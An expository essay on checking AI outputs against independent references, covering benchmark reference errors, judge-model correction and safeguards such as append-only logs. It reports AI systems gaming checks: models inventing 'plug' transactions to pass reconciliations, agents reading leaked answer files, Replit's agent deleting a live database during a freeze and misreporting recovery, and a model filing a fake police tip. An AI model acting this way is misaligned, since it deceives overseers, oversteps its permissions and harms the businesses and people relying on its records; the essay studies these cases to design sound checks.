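Using AI-written notes as a reference is a more immediate problem, because it doesn't depend on retraining. If a model invents a symptom and a doctor signs the note without noticing, checking the next summary against that note will confirm the invented symptom. Shih proposes that software label AI-assisted entries automatically and that hospitals keep a separate store of notes that physicians wrote without AI. With labels, a checker could see which entries are not independent of the model, though not whether those entries are true.

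### Treating a disagreement as an open question

Correcting a reference starts with the cases where the model disagrees with it, and reviewers shouldn't assume that the reference is right. In October 2026, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, using a program to compare their numerical answers with experts' solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems. The researchers took these back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

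This doesn't rule out errors in the solutions that Astra matched from the start. The answers were hard to guess, so an expert and Astra working separately would be unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance. But some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so they and Astra could have made the same mistake.

Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a formal version of this approach, called audit-then-score. The researchers wanted to test software that checks claims in long AI-written research reports. They asked specialists with PhD-level training to label claims in their own fields, and secretly included some claims whose answers the researchers already knew. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of these correctly. They had to find the evidence themselves, and verifying one claim could mean reading several long papers.

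In audit-then-score, a disagreement leads to the following steps:

1. The AI checker submits its evidence and a written argument against the current label.
2. An auditor, who may be one of the specialists, compares this with the reasons behind the label.
3. If the checker has the better case, the auditor changes the label.
4. Only then does the checker receive a score.

After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. Amazon attributes the increase to the easier task, since comparing two arguments takes less work than starting from nothing. The specialists also spent more total time on the claims, which probably helped.

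The hidden claims are the most useful part of the design. Without them, Amazon would have known only that auditors often accepted the checker's arguments, which could have been persuasive but wrong. The checker scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, compared with 69.1% for an earlier research system, but this is weaker evidence because the process had let an AI checker argue for its answers before scoring.

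### The bias from re-examining only disagreements

Reviewing only the answers where the model and the reference disagree can correct reference errors that counted against the model, but it can't find those that counted in its favour. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the reference is wrong on 100 of them. On those 100, the model is right 50 times, repeats the reference's mistake 30 times and makes a different mistake 20 times.

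| Case | Questions | Counted as right at first | Counted as right after the review | Really right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Only the reference right | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 1,000 | 75% | 80% | 77% |

Every change in the review was correct, yet the score went from two points too low to three points too high. The 30 shared errors stayed because nobody looked at them.

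In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six physics benchmarks. On four of them, experts saved time by reviewing only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. Of these 250 apparent failures, the experts blamed 143 on the benchmark, 95 on the grading software and only 12 on the model. This is strong evidence that the original scores were too low, but the corrected scores are harder to interpret.

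On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after experts removed 86 flawed questions, leaving 116 of the original 202. In an average attempt, the model answered about 96 questions correctly before the audit and 91 after it, so nearly all of the rise came from the shorter list. Any flawed question on which the model had matched a wrong reference answer probably stayed in.

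The experts reviewed all 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of materials, regardless of the model's answers. They repaired 29 and removed one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. That increase can't come from reviewing only failures, but the repairs may also have made the questions clearer and therefore easier.

The same bias can distort a comparison between models. For SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks partly by examining the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They were therefore less likely to notice a task that wrongly rejected only another model's fix. The effect is probably small, because this search contributed 39 of the 200 flagged tasks, and a separate audit compared the instructions and tests of all 731 tasks. Where models' failures are the main source of repairs, reviewers should examine the disagreements of every model in the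 comparison.

Even that misses errors that all the models share with the reference. Zhou and colleagues found these hardest to detect in BIRD. Their software caught 95% of plainly wrong queries but only four of seven errors caused by inconsistent data, because all four models had searched the same faulty tables.

Reviewers can estimate the remaining error by also checking a random sample of agreements. In the 1,000-question example, the model and the reference agree on 750 answers, of which 30 (4%) are wrong. A sample of 150 would contain about six wrong answers, which suggests 30 in all and lowers the score from 80% to 77%. The corrected score has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

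## When the model can see the check or change the record

By definition, a model can't change an anchor, but companies often give a model access to a check or to the records behind it, and a pass then means less. Suppose the design firm in the March example lets a model close the month as soon as its cash account matches the bank statement. The model has entered a $12,000 receipt twice, so cash is $12,000 too high. It should delete the duplicate, but it could also close the gap by inventing a $12,000 expense, an entry accountants call a plug. Cash would then match the bank, and debits would still equal credits. But customers would appear to owe $12,000 too little, and even with every other mistake corrected, the firm would report a loss of $10,500 instead of a profit of $1,500.

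### Three kinds of access

Even a good check weakens if the model can see the result and try again. Take the check from the correction formula, which rejects 95% of wrong answers. If a model keeps submitting different wrong answers and each has a separate 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^k,$$

or 40% for ten attempts. The real figure will be lower if the model repeats answers that have already failed, and higher if the error messages help it adjust. A pass on the tenth attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first, and a checker who doesn't log the attempts can't tell the two apart.

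Developers may also train a model on the results of a check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If a plug scores as well as a real correction and is easier to produce, training will favour plugs. The model may then keep producing them in live work, where it receives no scores. This can happen without contamination like that in SWE-bench Verified, because the habit can carry over to ledgers the model has never seen. Hiding what the graders test, as WorldSolver did with its physical laws, makes such habits harder to learn.

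Training on a score may also fail to teach the skill. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, tried to train a small model to find errors planted in the accounts and tax filings of invented Brazilian companies. By imitating verified examples, the model learned to write reports that were perfectly formatted, and so would pass a format check, but contained no findings of its own. After reinforcement learning, it still found nothing in any of 30 test runs.

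The third kind of access is permission to write to the record. A model that can edit the cash account controls one side of the reconciliation, so the bank's data are the only anchor. If it can also edit the stored bank data, the reconciliation no longer has an anchor.

### A balance sheet that doesn't follow from its entries

*FinBalance* (June 2026) measured how well models keep their own books consistent, and what happens when they see the result of a consistency check. Each of its 710 records is a bundle of invoices, contracts, bank statements and similar documents from an invented business. The easiest bundles have about 8–12 documents and the hardest about 25–35, some of them irrelevant. A model also gets the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. It must write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, produce a closing balance sheet and report any contradiction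 between documents.

The documents are consistent in 480 records. The other 230 each contain a planted contradiction, with ten records for each of 23 types. In one type, a company charges a customer no sales tax because of an expired exemption certificate. For these 230 records, the correct response is to name the type of contradiction and leave the entries and balance sheet empty.

For the consistent records, a fixed ledger program calculates the correct balance sheet. It also produces a second balance sheet by replaying the model's entries from the opening balances. The benchmark compares this second balance sheet and the one the model added up itself with the correct one, to the cent.

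| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

DeepSeek Chat reported the right balance sheet for about 32 of the 480 records, but its entries led to the right one for about 227. For most of the records that make up the difference, it chose suitable accounts and amounts but combined them wrongly. Software can combine the entries without a model, so a company that asks a model for entries has little reason to ask it for the totals too.

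The gap between the two columns can be small even when the books are wrong. Grok-4.3 wrote only 40% as many entries as it should have, so its balance sheets often agreed with incomplete books.

The replayed score also does not depend on which documents are cited. In a smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, so an accountant checking those entries would have opened the wrong invoice or contract. Stronger instructions to cite carefully lowered this rate by 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. The models seem to have had trouble picking out the right evidence rather than following the instruction to cite it.

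### Better totals, fewer contradictions found

The researchers then let three of the models with large gaps see the result of the replay. They used 143 records, of which 120 were consistent and 23 contained one contradiction each. After a model answered, the ledger program compared its reported balance sheet with the one implied by its entries. If they differed, the program returned the difference for each section, such as current assets of $48,500 in the balance sheet and $51,300 in the replay. It did not supply the correct answers, and the model had one chance to revise.

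The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30–33 percentage points in all three models. The improvement was real because the final score was based on the hidden correct answers, not on the comparison the models had seen. The gain was close to the 26–31 point gap between these models' reported and replayed scores on the full set, which suggests that the feedback mainly corrected mistakes in adding up. A company could get much the same benefit by having the ledger program write the balance sheet.

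Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. On 45 records, Gemini's entries were right but its balance sheet was wrong. One revision after feedback fixed 38 of the 45. When the researchers instead sampled three new answers and used the ledger program to select one, only 13 were right.

But the models became worse at naming contradictions. Of the 23 records with contradictions, Gemini correctly identified 3 fewer, Qwen 4 fewer and Claude Haiku 12 fewer (drops of 13, 17 and 52 percentage points). Gemini's loss was not statistically significant, though it was only one record smaller than Qwen's. With a second round of feedback, Gemini's total gain rose from 39 to 43 of the 120 balance sheets, but its loss on contradictions grew from 3 to 5 records, and this larger loss was significant.

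The researchers think this happens because the feedback pushes models to reconcile figures when they should report a contradiction. If a model's first answer misses the contradiction, the program replies with differences between totals. The model then works on the totals instead of reconsidering whether the documents can all be true.

This is plausible, since the feedback covers only totals, but it doesn't fully explain the results. If a model's first answer missed the contradiction in a record, that record already counted as a failure, so feedback couldn't lower the score there. The models must have failed to report some contradictions that they had identified in the ordinary test. They may have withdrawn correct warnings after seeing the differences, or the new set-up may have changed their first answers. Comparing each model's answers before and after the feedback would show which happened.

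The score also requires the model to name the exact type of contradiction. In the main test, the six models noticed that something was wrong in 80% of attempts on contradictory records but named the right type in only 72%. Some of the loss after feedback could therefore come from models that noticed a contradiction but mislabeled it. For a company, a mislabeled warning would be much less serious than a balance sheet built on contradictory documents.

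One possible remedy is to ask the model whether the documents are consistent, record its answer, and only then show it the differences in the totals. The model could still miss a contradiction, but it couldn't erase a warning it had already given.

The companies are invented, their documents are clean and readable, and none of the six models is among the strongest available today. The fall in reported contradictions is also based on very few records, so it isn't a good estimate of the size of this side effect, but it is a reason to measure the effect whenever a company adds feedback.

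### A year of closes that kept passing

In an earlier experiment, models had to pass a reconciliation before they could continue. The New York company Penrose published the experiment, AccountingBench, in July 2025. Models closed the books of a real software company month by month for a year, and Penrose compared their results with a certified accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month but later differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

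The models had nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the website frontpage, Penrose explained that models could pass by inventing transactions or using unrelated ones to make the numbers add up, even though Penrose had explicitly told them not to.

A plug moves an error from an account that someone checks to one that nobody checks. Each month starts with the previous month's closing balances, so the error stays in the books while cash keeps matching the bank. This helps explain how the accounts could get worse while the checks still passed. Models also added errors by putting transactions in the wrong categories and recording some before working out what the source data meant. Penrose's figures don't show how much of the 15% came from plugs.

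People in the same discussion pointed out that human bookkeepers use plugs too. An accountant who labels a small difference as unexplained and comes back to it later misleads nobody. The models' plugs were worse because the models recorded them as real transactions.

AccountingBench covered one company and models from mid-2025, and there doesn't seem to be a direct replication. The nearest later test, the accounting benchmark by Benchek and colleagues, shows each company at a single month-end, so errors can't build up from month to month. Its grading model also receives only the final message, not the steps that led to it, and could miss an invented entry if the message was right. *Claude is my accountant now* (Moriarity, 2026) describes a project similar to Penrose's for a business with about $20,000 in annual revenue. So few transactions would be a weak test of whether errors accumulate.

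### Changed and invented records in live systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) reports Lemkin's claim that the agent had also generated more than 4,000 fake users. If fake users enter the table that a checker relies on, a report that counts them will still match the database.

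When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that restoring the old data wouldn't work, but he recovered it anyway. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the database had been restored from a backup and blamed the agent's claim on "hallucination". The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence of what caused the deletion because it came from the same model. The backup mattered more than what the agent wrote, and it would have been useless if the agent had been able to delete it too.

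Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising to separate development and live databases automatically, improve recovery tools, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. With the databases separated, an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only the development copy.

A more recent incident involved another organisation's records. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model filed a fabricated tip about an unsolved killing through a public website in July 2026. The model was running a test on randomly selected websites, and police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. A detective or another model searching the tips during those months could have found apparent support for a false lead.

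According to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions. A tip form doesn't obviously fall under any of these. An instruction can fail because a model ignores it, as in Lemkin's case, or because it doesn't clearly cover the situation. Blocking all form submissions during the test would have avoided both problems.

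### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld answers | Copying the answer or adjusting work to fit it | Other files may hint at the answer |
| Read-only access to the reference | Changing the reference to match the output | The model may misread it |
| Append-only log | Deleting or rewriting old entries | A new entry may be false |
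| Dated snapshot held by another party | Changing the past without leaving a difference | The record may already be wrong on that date |
| Separate recorder and checker | Approving one's own entries | They may share errors, especially if both use the same model |
| Reward for reporting that records don't reconcile | Plugging a gap because only a match earns credit | The model may report too many mismatches or miss a real one |

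A model that does bookkeeping can write draft entries in a separate area, and a person or program with its own login can check and post them. The bank should send its statement directly to the checker, so that the model never handles the only copy. Benchek and colleagues tested a milder form of this separation in an agent system where the helper agents that look up information have read-only tools. It scored 1.2 points higher on average than the standard system, so limiting access doesn't necessarily make the work worse.

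### Answers that leak through other files

Even after the answer key is deleted, other files can help a model find the answers. In the first version of their audit test, Theodoro and Theodoro left a file within the agents' reach that listed the types of planted error. Agents had opened it in most of the runs they inspected afterwards, so they no longer treat those results as a clean measure of ability. In the next version, agents searched the accounts through a read-only index, and they had not read the file in any of the inspected runs.

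But that version had a less obvious leak, because the list of scanned documents could hint at whether a company's records contained an error. Theodoro and Theodoro measure performance by the expected cost of mistakes in reais, Brazil's currency, counting likely fines for missed errors and time wasted on false alarms. On poor-quality scans, a model that could view the images had an expected cost 5,084 reais lower per company than a simple program that relied on text recognition. When they generated new companies whose document lists gave no hint, the model's expected cost was 888 reais higher than the program's, a difference small enough to be chance.

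The leak may not explain the whole reversal, because the companies had also changed. A safety test on the new set also failed, so Theodoro and Theodoro call those results exploratory. They still withdrew their earlier claim about the benefit of viewing images.

### How a chained log exposes changes

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. Permissions can enforce this, but an administrator, or an agent with an administrator's login, may be able to change the permissions.

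A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. For each new entry $x_i$, the software calculates

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, x_i),$$

so each code depends on the entry and on the code before it. If someone changes the fifth of 100 entries, the fifth code no longer fits. Recalculating it changes the sixth, and so on up to the hundredth.

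Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of these codes and leave a consistent chain, so someone else needs to keep a snapshot. If the company sends the hundredth code to its auditor on 30 June, the auditor can later recalculate the chain and check whether the hundredth code still matches. A full copy of the log would also show which entry had changed. The later versions of Theodoro and Theodoro's test use a chained log and are designed to stop the run if the chain breaks.

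Neither the log nor the snapshot would have exposed the invented expense in the March example, because the model would have added it as a new entry before the month closed, and the chain would have preserved it like any other entry.

### Credit for reporting a mismatch

If a model earns credit only for records that match, a plug is always worth trying when it can't find the real error. Suppose it earns 1 point for closing a month, and auditors later catch a share $c$ of plugs and replace that point with a penalty of $L$ points. A plug then earns, on average,

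$$(1-c) - cL.$$

If auditors catch 20% of plugs and the penalty is 2 points, a plug earns an average of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points, which is better than reporting an unresolved difference for no credit. Awarding half a point for each report would make reporting score higher than a plug, but giving up would then also score higher than any honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of success.

A developer can reduce this problem by using test cases with known contradictions and rewarding only correct reports. On the 230 contradictory records in *FinBalance*, for example, a model gets credit only if it names the right type of contradiction. Audits still matter, because a model that assigns a contradiction a low probability may still use a plug. If auditors caught half of all plugs at the same penalty, a plug would lose half a point on average.

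How readily a model should report problems depends on the cost of a false alarm. Theodoro and Theodoro added an AI agent to a strong rule-based program that checked 60 invented companies. The agent found 9 more errors but raised 123 false alarms. At 250 reais per false alarm, the agent lowered the average cost slightly, though the difference could be due to chance. Above about 581 reais, the false alarms would have cost more than the extra findings saved.

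## Outputs with no anchor, or only part of one

Some claims have no anchor. For example, no record can confirm that a new furnace saved a factory 100 MWh in June, because nobody can measure how much energy the factory would have used that month without it. A checker's options depend on why the anchor is missing.

| Why the anchor is missing | Example from a factory report | How someone might still get one |
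|---|---|---|
| The outcome lies in the future | The plant will use 1,300 MWh in December | Wait until the end of December |
| The claim concerns what would have happened otherwise | The new furnace saved 100 MWh in June | Run the old and new furnaces in randomly chosen weeks and compare the averages |
| Nobody recorded the fact | The furnace stood idle for nine hours on 3 June | Start recording now, which helps only with later claims |
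| The record is confidential | A competitor pays less for its electricity | Ask whoever holds the record to make the comparison and pass on only the verdict |
| Competent people disagree | The plant had 12 "serious" stoppages | Agree on a definition first, or accept several answers |

Two of these remedies are weaker than they seem. The furnace experiment estimates an average saving, so it can't show what the plant would have used in June. A checker who relies on a confidential record has to trust the person who holds it, as EY trusted Wirecard's trustee.

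### Three engineers and 30 disputed columns

In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) measured how far experts can disagree about a reference. They audited ELT-Bench, a test in which AI agents gather data from several sources, load it into a database and turn it into new tables. A script compares each column of an agent's tables with a reference column.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed to match 660 reference columns. A second AI agent, the auditor, found queries that reproduced 630 of them. It found no reasonable reading of the instructions that explained the other 30. One of these was meant to show whether "the most influential user" had written a post. Its values matched only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th, and left out users with scores above 87,000.

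The auditor proposed new values for the 30 columns. To test them, three data engineers each wrote their own queries from the task description and the source data, without seeing the reference or the proposals. Pairs of engineers got the same result for 57.8% of the columns on average, ranging from 46.7% to 70.0%. All three engineers got different results on six columns. At least two agreed on the other 24, but their result matched the auditor's proposal on only ten. Zanoli and colleagues concluded that any replacement would be arbitrary and removed all 30 columns, or 1.2% of the benchmark.

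That may have been too strict. The reported percentages imply that all three engineers agreed on 14 columns and that two agreed against the third on ten. When three people working separately get the same values, the description probably has one natural reading, so the benchmark could have kept those 14 columns with corrected values. The 57.8% average across all the columns hides this difference.

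The researchers deliberately kept another 32 columns with ambiguous descriptions. One column is for the number of matches a football team won in "the 2010 season". The agent chose 2009/10, while the reference used 2010/11. Zanoli and colleagues argue that agents should be able to handle unclear instructions. But an agent that can't ask which season the user means has to guess, so its score on these columns depends partly on luck.

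### What a pass rate leaves out

Even when some of an output's claims have anchors, others usually don't. Let $c$ be the coverage, the share of claims that an anchor can check. If a model is right on a share $a_1$ of those claims and $a_0$ of the rest, its overall accuracy is

$$a = c\,a_1 + (1-c)\,a_0.$$

With 60% coverage and a 95% pass rate, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Checking the same 60% more carefully wouldn't narrow this range much.

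The model may be right on fewer than 95% of the remaining claims, because claims with anchors are often easier. A model can copy a sales figure from a company's filing, but it has to work out why sales fell. If it is right on 70% of the claims that nobody can check, its overall accuracy is 85%.

How many claims can be checked also depends on the anchor. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared claims from AI-written biographies with web search results and with the person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. The paper also shows how a model can raise its score with easy claims. In one answer, the scoring software counted "was a community leader" twice because the second version had a typo. One training method led a model to increase its reward through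 repetitions like this.

Developers also score the unchecked claims in very different ways. In *NewsBench* (2026), raters mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, so ambiguous and disputed claims count as true. *Nomad* (2026) gives a quarter of a point to a claim whose cited source the software can't retrieve. Consider a report with 100 claims, of which an anchor supports 57, contradicts three and doesn't cover 40:

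| Treatment of the 40 uncovered claims | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as true | 97% |
| Leave them out | 95% |
| Give each a quarter of a point | 67% |
| Count them as false | 57% |

A reader who knows the coverage can convert any of these scores into the others, so a pass rate should always come with it.

Software tests sometimes reject working code, and they check only part of what makes code good. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on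 what the agents can do, because they dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

### Correcting a model judge with a few anchors

Sometimes every output could have an anchor, but obtaining them all would cost too much. A team may then ask a model to judge the outputs. Without any anchors, the team can't tell how wrong the judge is, and adding a second judge doesn't solve the problem. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two automatic verifiers checked 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The true rate could be below 8.7% or above 31.1%, because both verifiers may raise the same false alarms or miss the same errors.

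A small random sample with anchors makes it possible to estimate the judge's error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this from older techniques in survey sampling. It takes the judge's average over all outputs and subtracts its average error on the anchored sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f_j - y_j\right).$$

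Here $f$ is the judge's verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), $y$ is the verdict from the anchor, $N$ is the number of outputs the judge rated, and $n$ is the number with anchors.

Suppose a judge rates 92% of 10,000 outputs as correct. In a random sample of 200 of them, it rates 93% as correct, but the anchors show that only 85% are. The judge overestimates accuracy by 8 points on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 92 − 8 = 84%.

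The uncertainty depends on how much the judge's error varies. If the judge is too generous on 9% of the sample and too harsh on 1%, then $f - y$ is +1 for 9% of outputs, −1 for 1% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. The 95% interval therefore extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0936}{200} + \frac{0.0736}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.043$$

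on either side, or about 4 points. Nearly all of this comes from the small sample, so running the judge on another 10,000 outputs would hardly help.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 92% | ± 0.5 points |
| 200 anchors alone | 85% | ± 4.9 points |
| Judge corrected with the anchors | 84% | ± 4.3 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong number. The corrected estimate is only slightly more precise than the estimate from the 200 anchors alone, and matches what about 270 anchors would give. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), also adjusts the judge's weight, from none to full. In this example the best weight is about 0.75, which gives the precision of about 280 anchors. If the judge's verdicts were useless, the weight would fall towards zero, leaving the estimate from the anchors.

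The correction for a faulty reference could also use these 200 outputs. It would give an estimate of 82%, with an interval about twice as wide, because the team would have only 30 wrong outputs from which to estimate how often the judge catches an error.

### If the 200 outputs are not a random sample

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The outputs with anchors must come from the same population as the rest, which random selection ensures. The judge must not have been trained on those outputs, and it must have the information it needs for every output. The method also treats the anchors as correct, so it can't remove errors in them.

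Suppose that half of the 10,000 outputs are figures copied from records and half are explanations, which the judge finds harder to assess.

| Outputs | Judge accepts | Really correct | Judge too generous by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied figures | 97% | 95% | 2 points |
| Explanations | 87% | 73% | 14 points |
| All | 92% | 84% | 8 points |

A random sample will contain both kinds and show an average gap of about 8 points. But a team in a hurry might choose 200 copied figures, because their anchors are easy to find. If the judge is too generous on 3% of these figures and too harsh on 1%, the team would see a gap of 2 points and estimate an accuracy of 92 − 2 = 90%, with an interval of about ± 3 points. That interval is narrower than the one from the random sample, but it doesn't contain the true accuracy of 84%. Adding more copied figures would narrow it further around 90%.

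Nothing in those 200 outputs would reveal the mistake. Song and colleagues call the assumptions about the sample and the judge's training largely untestable, and advise researchers to justify them through the study's design.

If the team has anchors for at least some explanations, it can correct each group separately and weight the results by the groups' true shares. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines this kind of reweighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. Reweighting can't help if no explanation has an anchor. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of clothes and must also work on pictures rotated by 20 degrees. Under the paper's assumed limit on how much the two conditions differ, the researchers could estimate the error rate to the required precision with labels for both kinds of picture, but not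 with labels for unrotated pictures alone, however many they used.

Validation is harder when an output's correctness affects whether it gets an anchor. For example, customers may report only wrong answers. Song and colleagues found that every method they tried was biased in this situation, including one that used the anchored cases alone.

### How well the corrections work on real judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They tried to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged all the answers. The researchers used a random 10% of the human votes as anchors and repeated the test 1,000 times with different samples.

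A 90% interval should contain the true rate 90% of the time. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the judge's uncorrected intervals never contained it. *PPI++* corrected for the judges' bias and came close to 90% for all six, but its intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average. The true rates were between 45% and 52%, so these intervals were usually too wide to show which model people preferred. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak added no useful precision.

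Comparing two models is riskier, because a judge may be better at assessing one than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
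| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction for a faulty reference, with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| *PPI++*, with separate anchors for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the result much worse, because the judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers but moderately good on Qwen's. Separate anchors gave the right winner but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates for each model before sharing a correction between them, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor.

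A judge's scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated studies in which two groups were equally good but the judge was biased. On rating scales, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when agreement with people was 0.80–0.90, a level that researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small, consistent bias becomes statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

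Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group, chosen at random, and calls random selection "not optional". Developers must also tune the judge on other data. Even changing its prompt after looking at a few disagreements counts as tuning. To decide whether a judge is worth using, researchers can calculate the effective number of anchors,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the anchors. Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and giving up on judges below 0.2. The judge in the 84% example agrees with the anchors on 90% of outputs, but its $\rho^2$ is only 0.30, partly because it accepts 18 of the 30 wrong outputs in the sample.

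Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, even the best correction for the judge's errors can at most halve the number of anchors needed. In their experiments, the number fell by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A team testing a new model that may be better than any available judge should therefore expect to need at least half as many anchors as it would without a judge.

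### Waiting for the outcome

If an anchor is missing because the event hasn't happened yet, the outcome can later serve as one that is independent of the model. For example, a team can check a forecast of December's electricity use against December's meter readings, which the forecast can't change. The team has to save the forecast with its date, and it needs many forecasts to test a stated probability. If the model gives a pump a 70% chance of failing and the pump survives, that single result is weak evidence against the forecast.

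Waiting for the outcome no longer works if people act on the forecast. If the plant replaces every pump that the model predicts will fail, nobody will learn whether those pumps would have failed, and the only recorded outcomes will be for pumps the model predicted would keep working. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Where a failure would be cheap and harmless, the plant could leave a few randomly chosen flagged pumps in service and use their outcomes to estimate the model's error rate.

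### Deriving the answer again

A person can also work out the answer from the source documents without seeing the model's version, as the three engineers did. Their method is then independent of the model, but both use the same evidence, so a faulty meter would make both answers wrong. If a second model did this instead of a person, it might also repeat the first one's mistakes.

Having several people derive the answer separately can also show whether the question has one answer. If only one engineer had worked on the six columns where all three differed, the resulting reference would have looked usable.

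### Testing related inputs

Software testers often don't know the right answer for an input but do know how the answers to two inputs should relate. Checking that relation is called metamorphic testing. Suppose a model estimates that a machine will use 50 MWh in 1,000 hours and 80 MWh in 2,000 hours. If the machine always runs at the same power, the second figure should be twice the first, so at least one is wrong. Estimates of 60 and 120 MWh would pass this check even if the true figures were 50 and 100.

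This one-sided consistency check isn't independent, because both answers come from the same model. The expected relation can also be wrong. If the machine uses extra energy to warm up, doubling the hours won't quite double the total.

The same approach can measure particular biases in a judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's ordinary comparisons can't reveal whether it prefers neatly formatted answers because they are better or because they are neat. One remedy is to collect a few trusted labels, and another is to control the formatting and have the judge compare paired versions, which separates the effect of formatting from that of quality. The second remedy needs no anchor, but it won't reveal, for example, that the judge accepts false medical claims.

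### Asking a panel of experts

A panel of experts can be independent of the model if its members don't see the model's answer first, but they may not be independent of one another, since they may have learned the same mistaken rule. How much a panel can establish also depends on the question. A panel judging whether a scan shows a fracture is estimating a fact that a later operation might confirm. If the panel is choosing the best business plan, its opinion partly defines the right answer, and another panel may define it differently.

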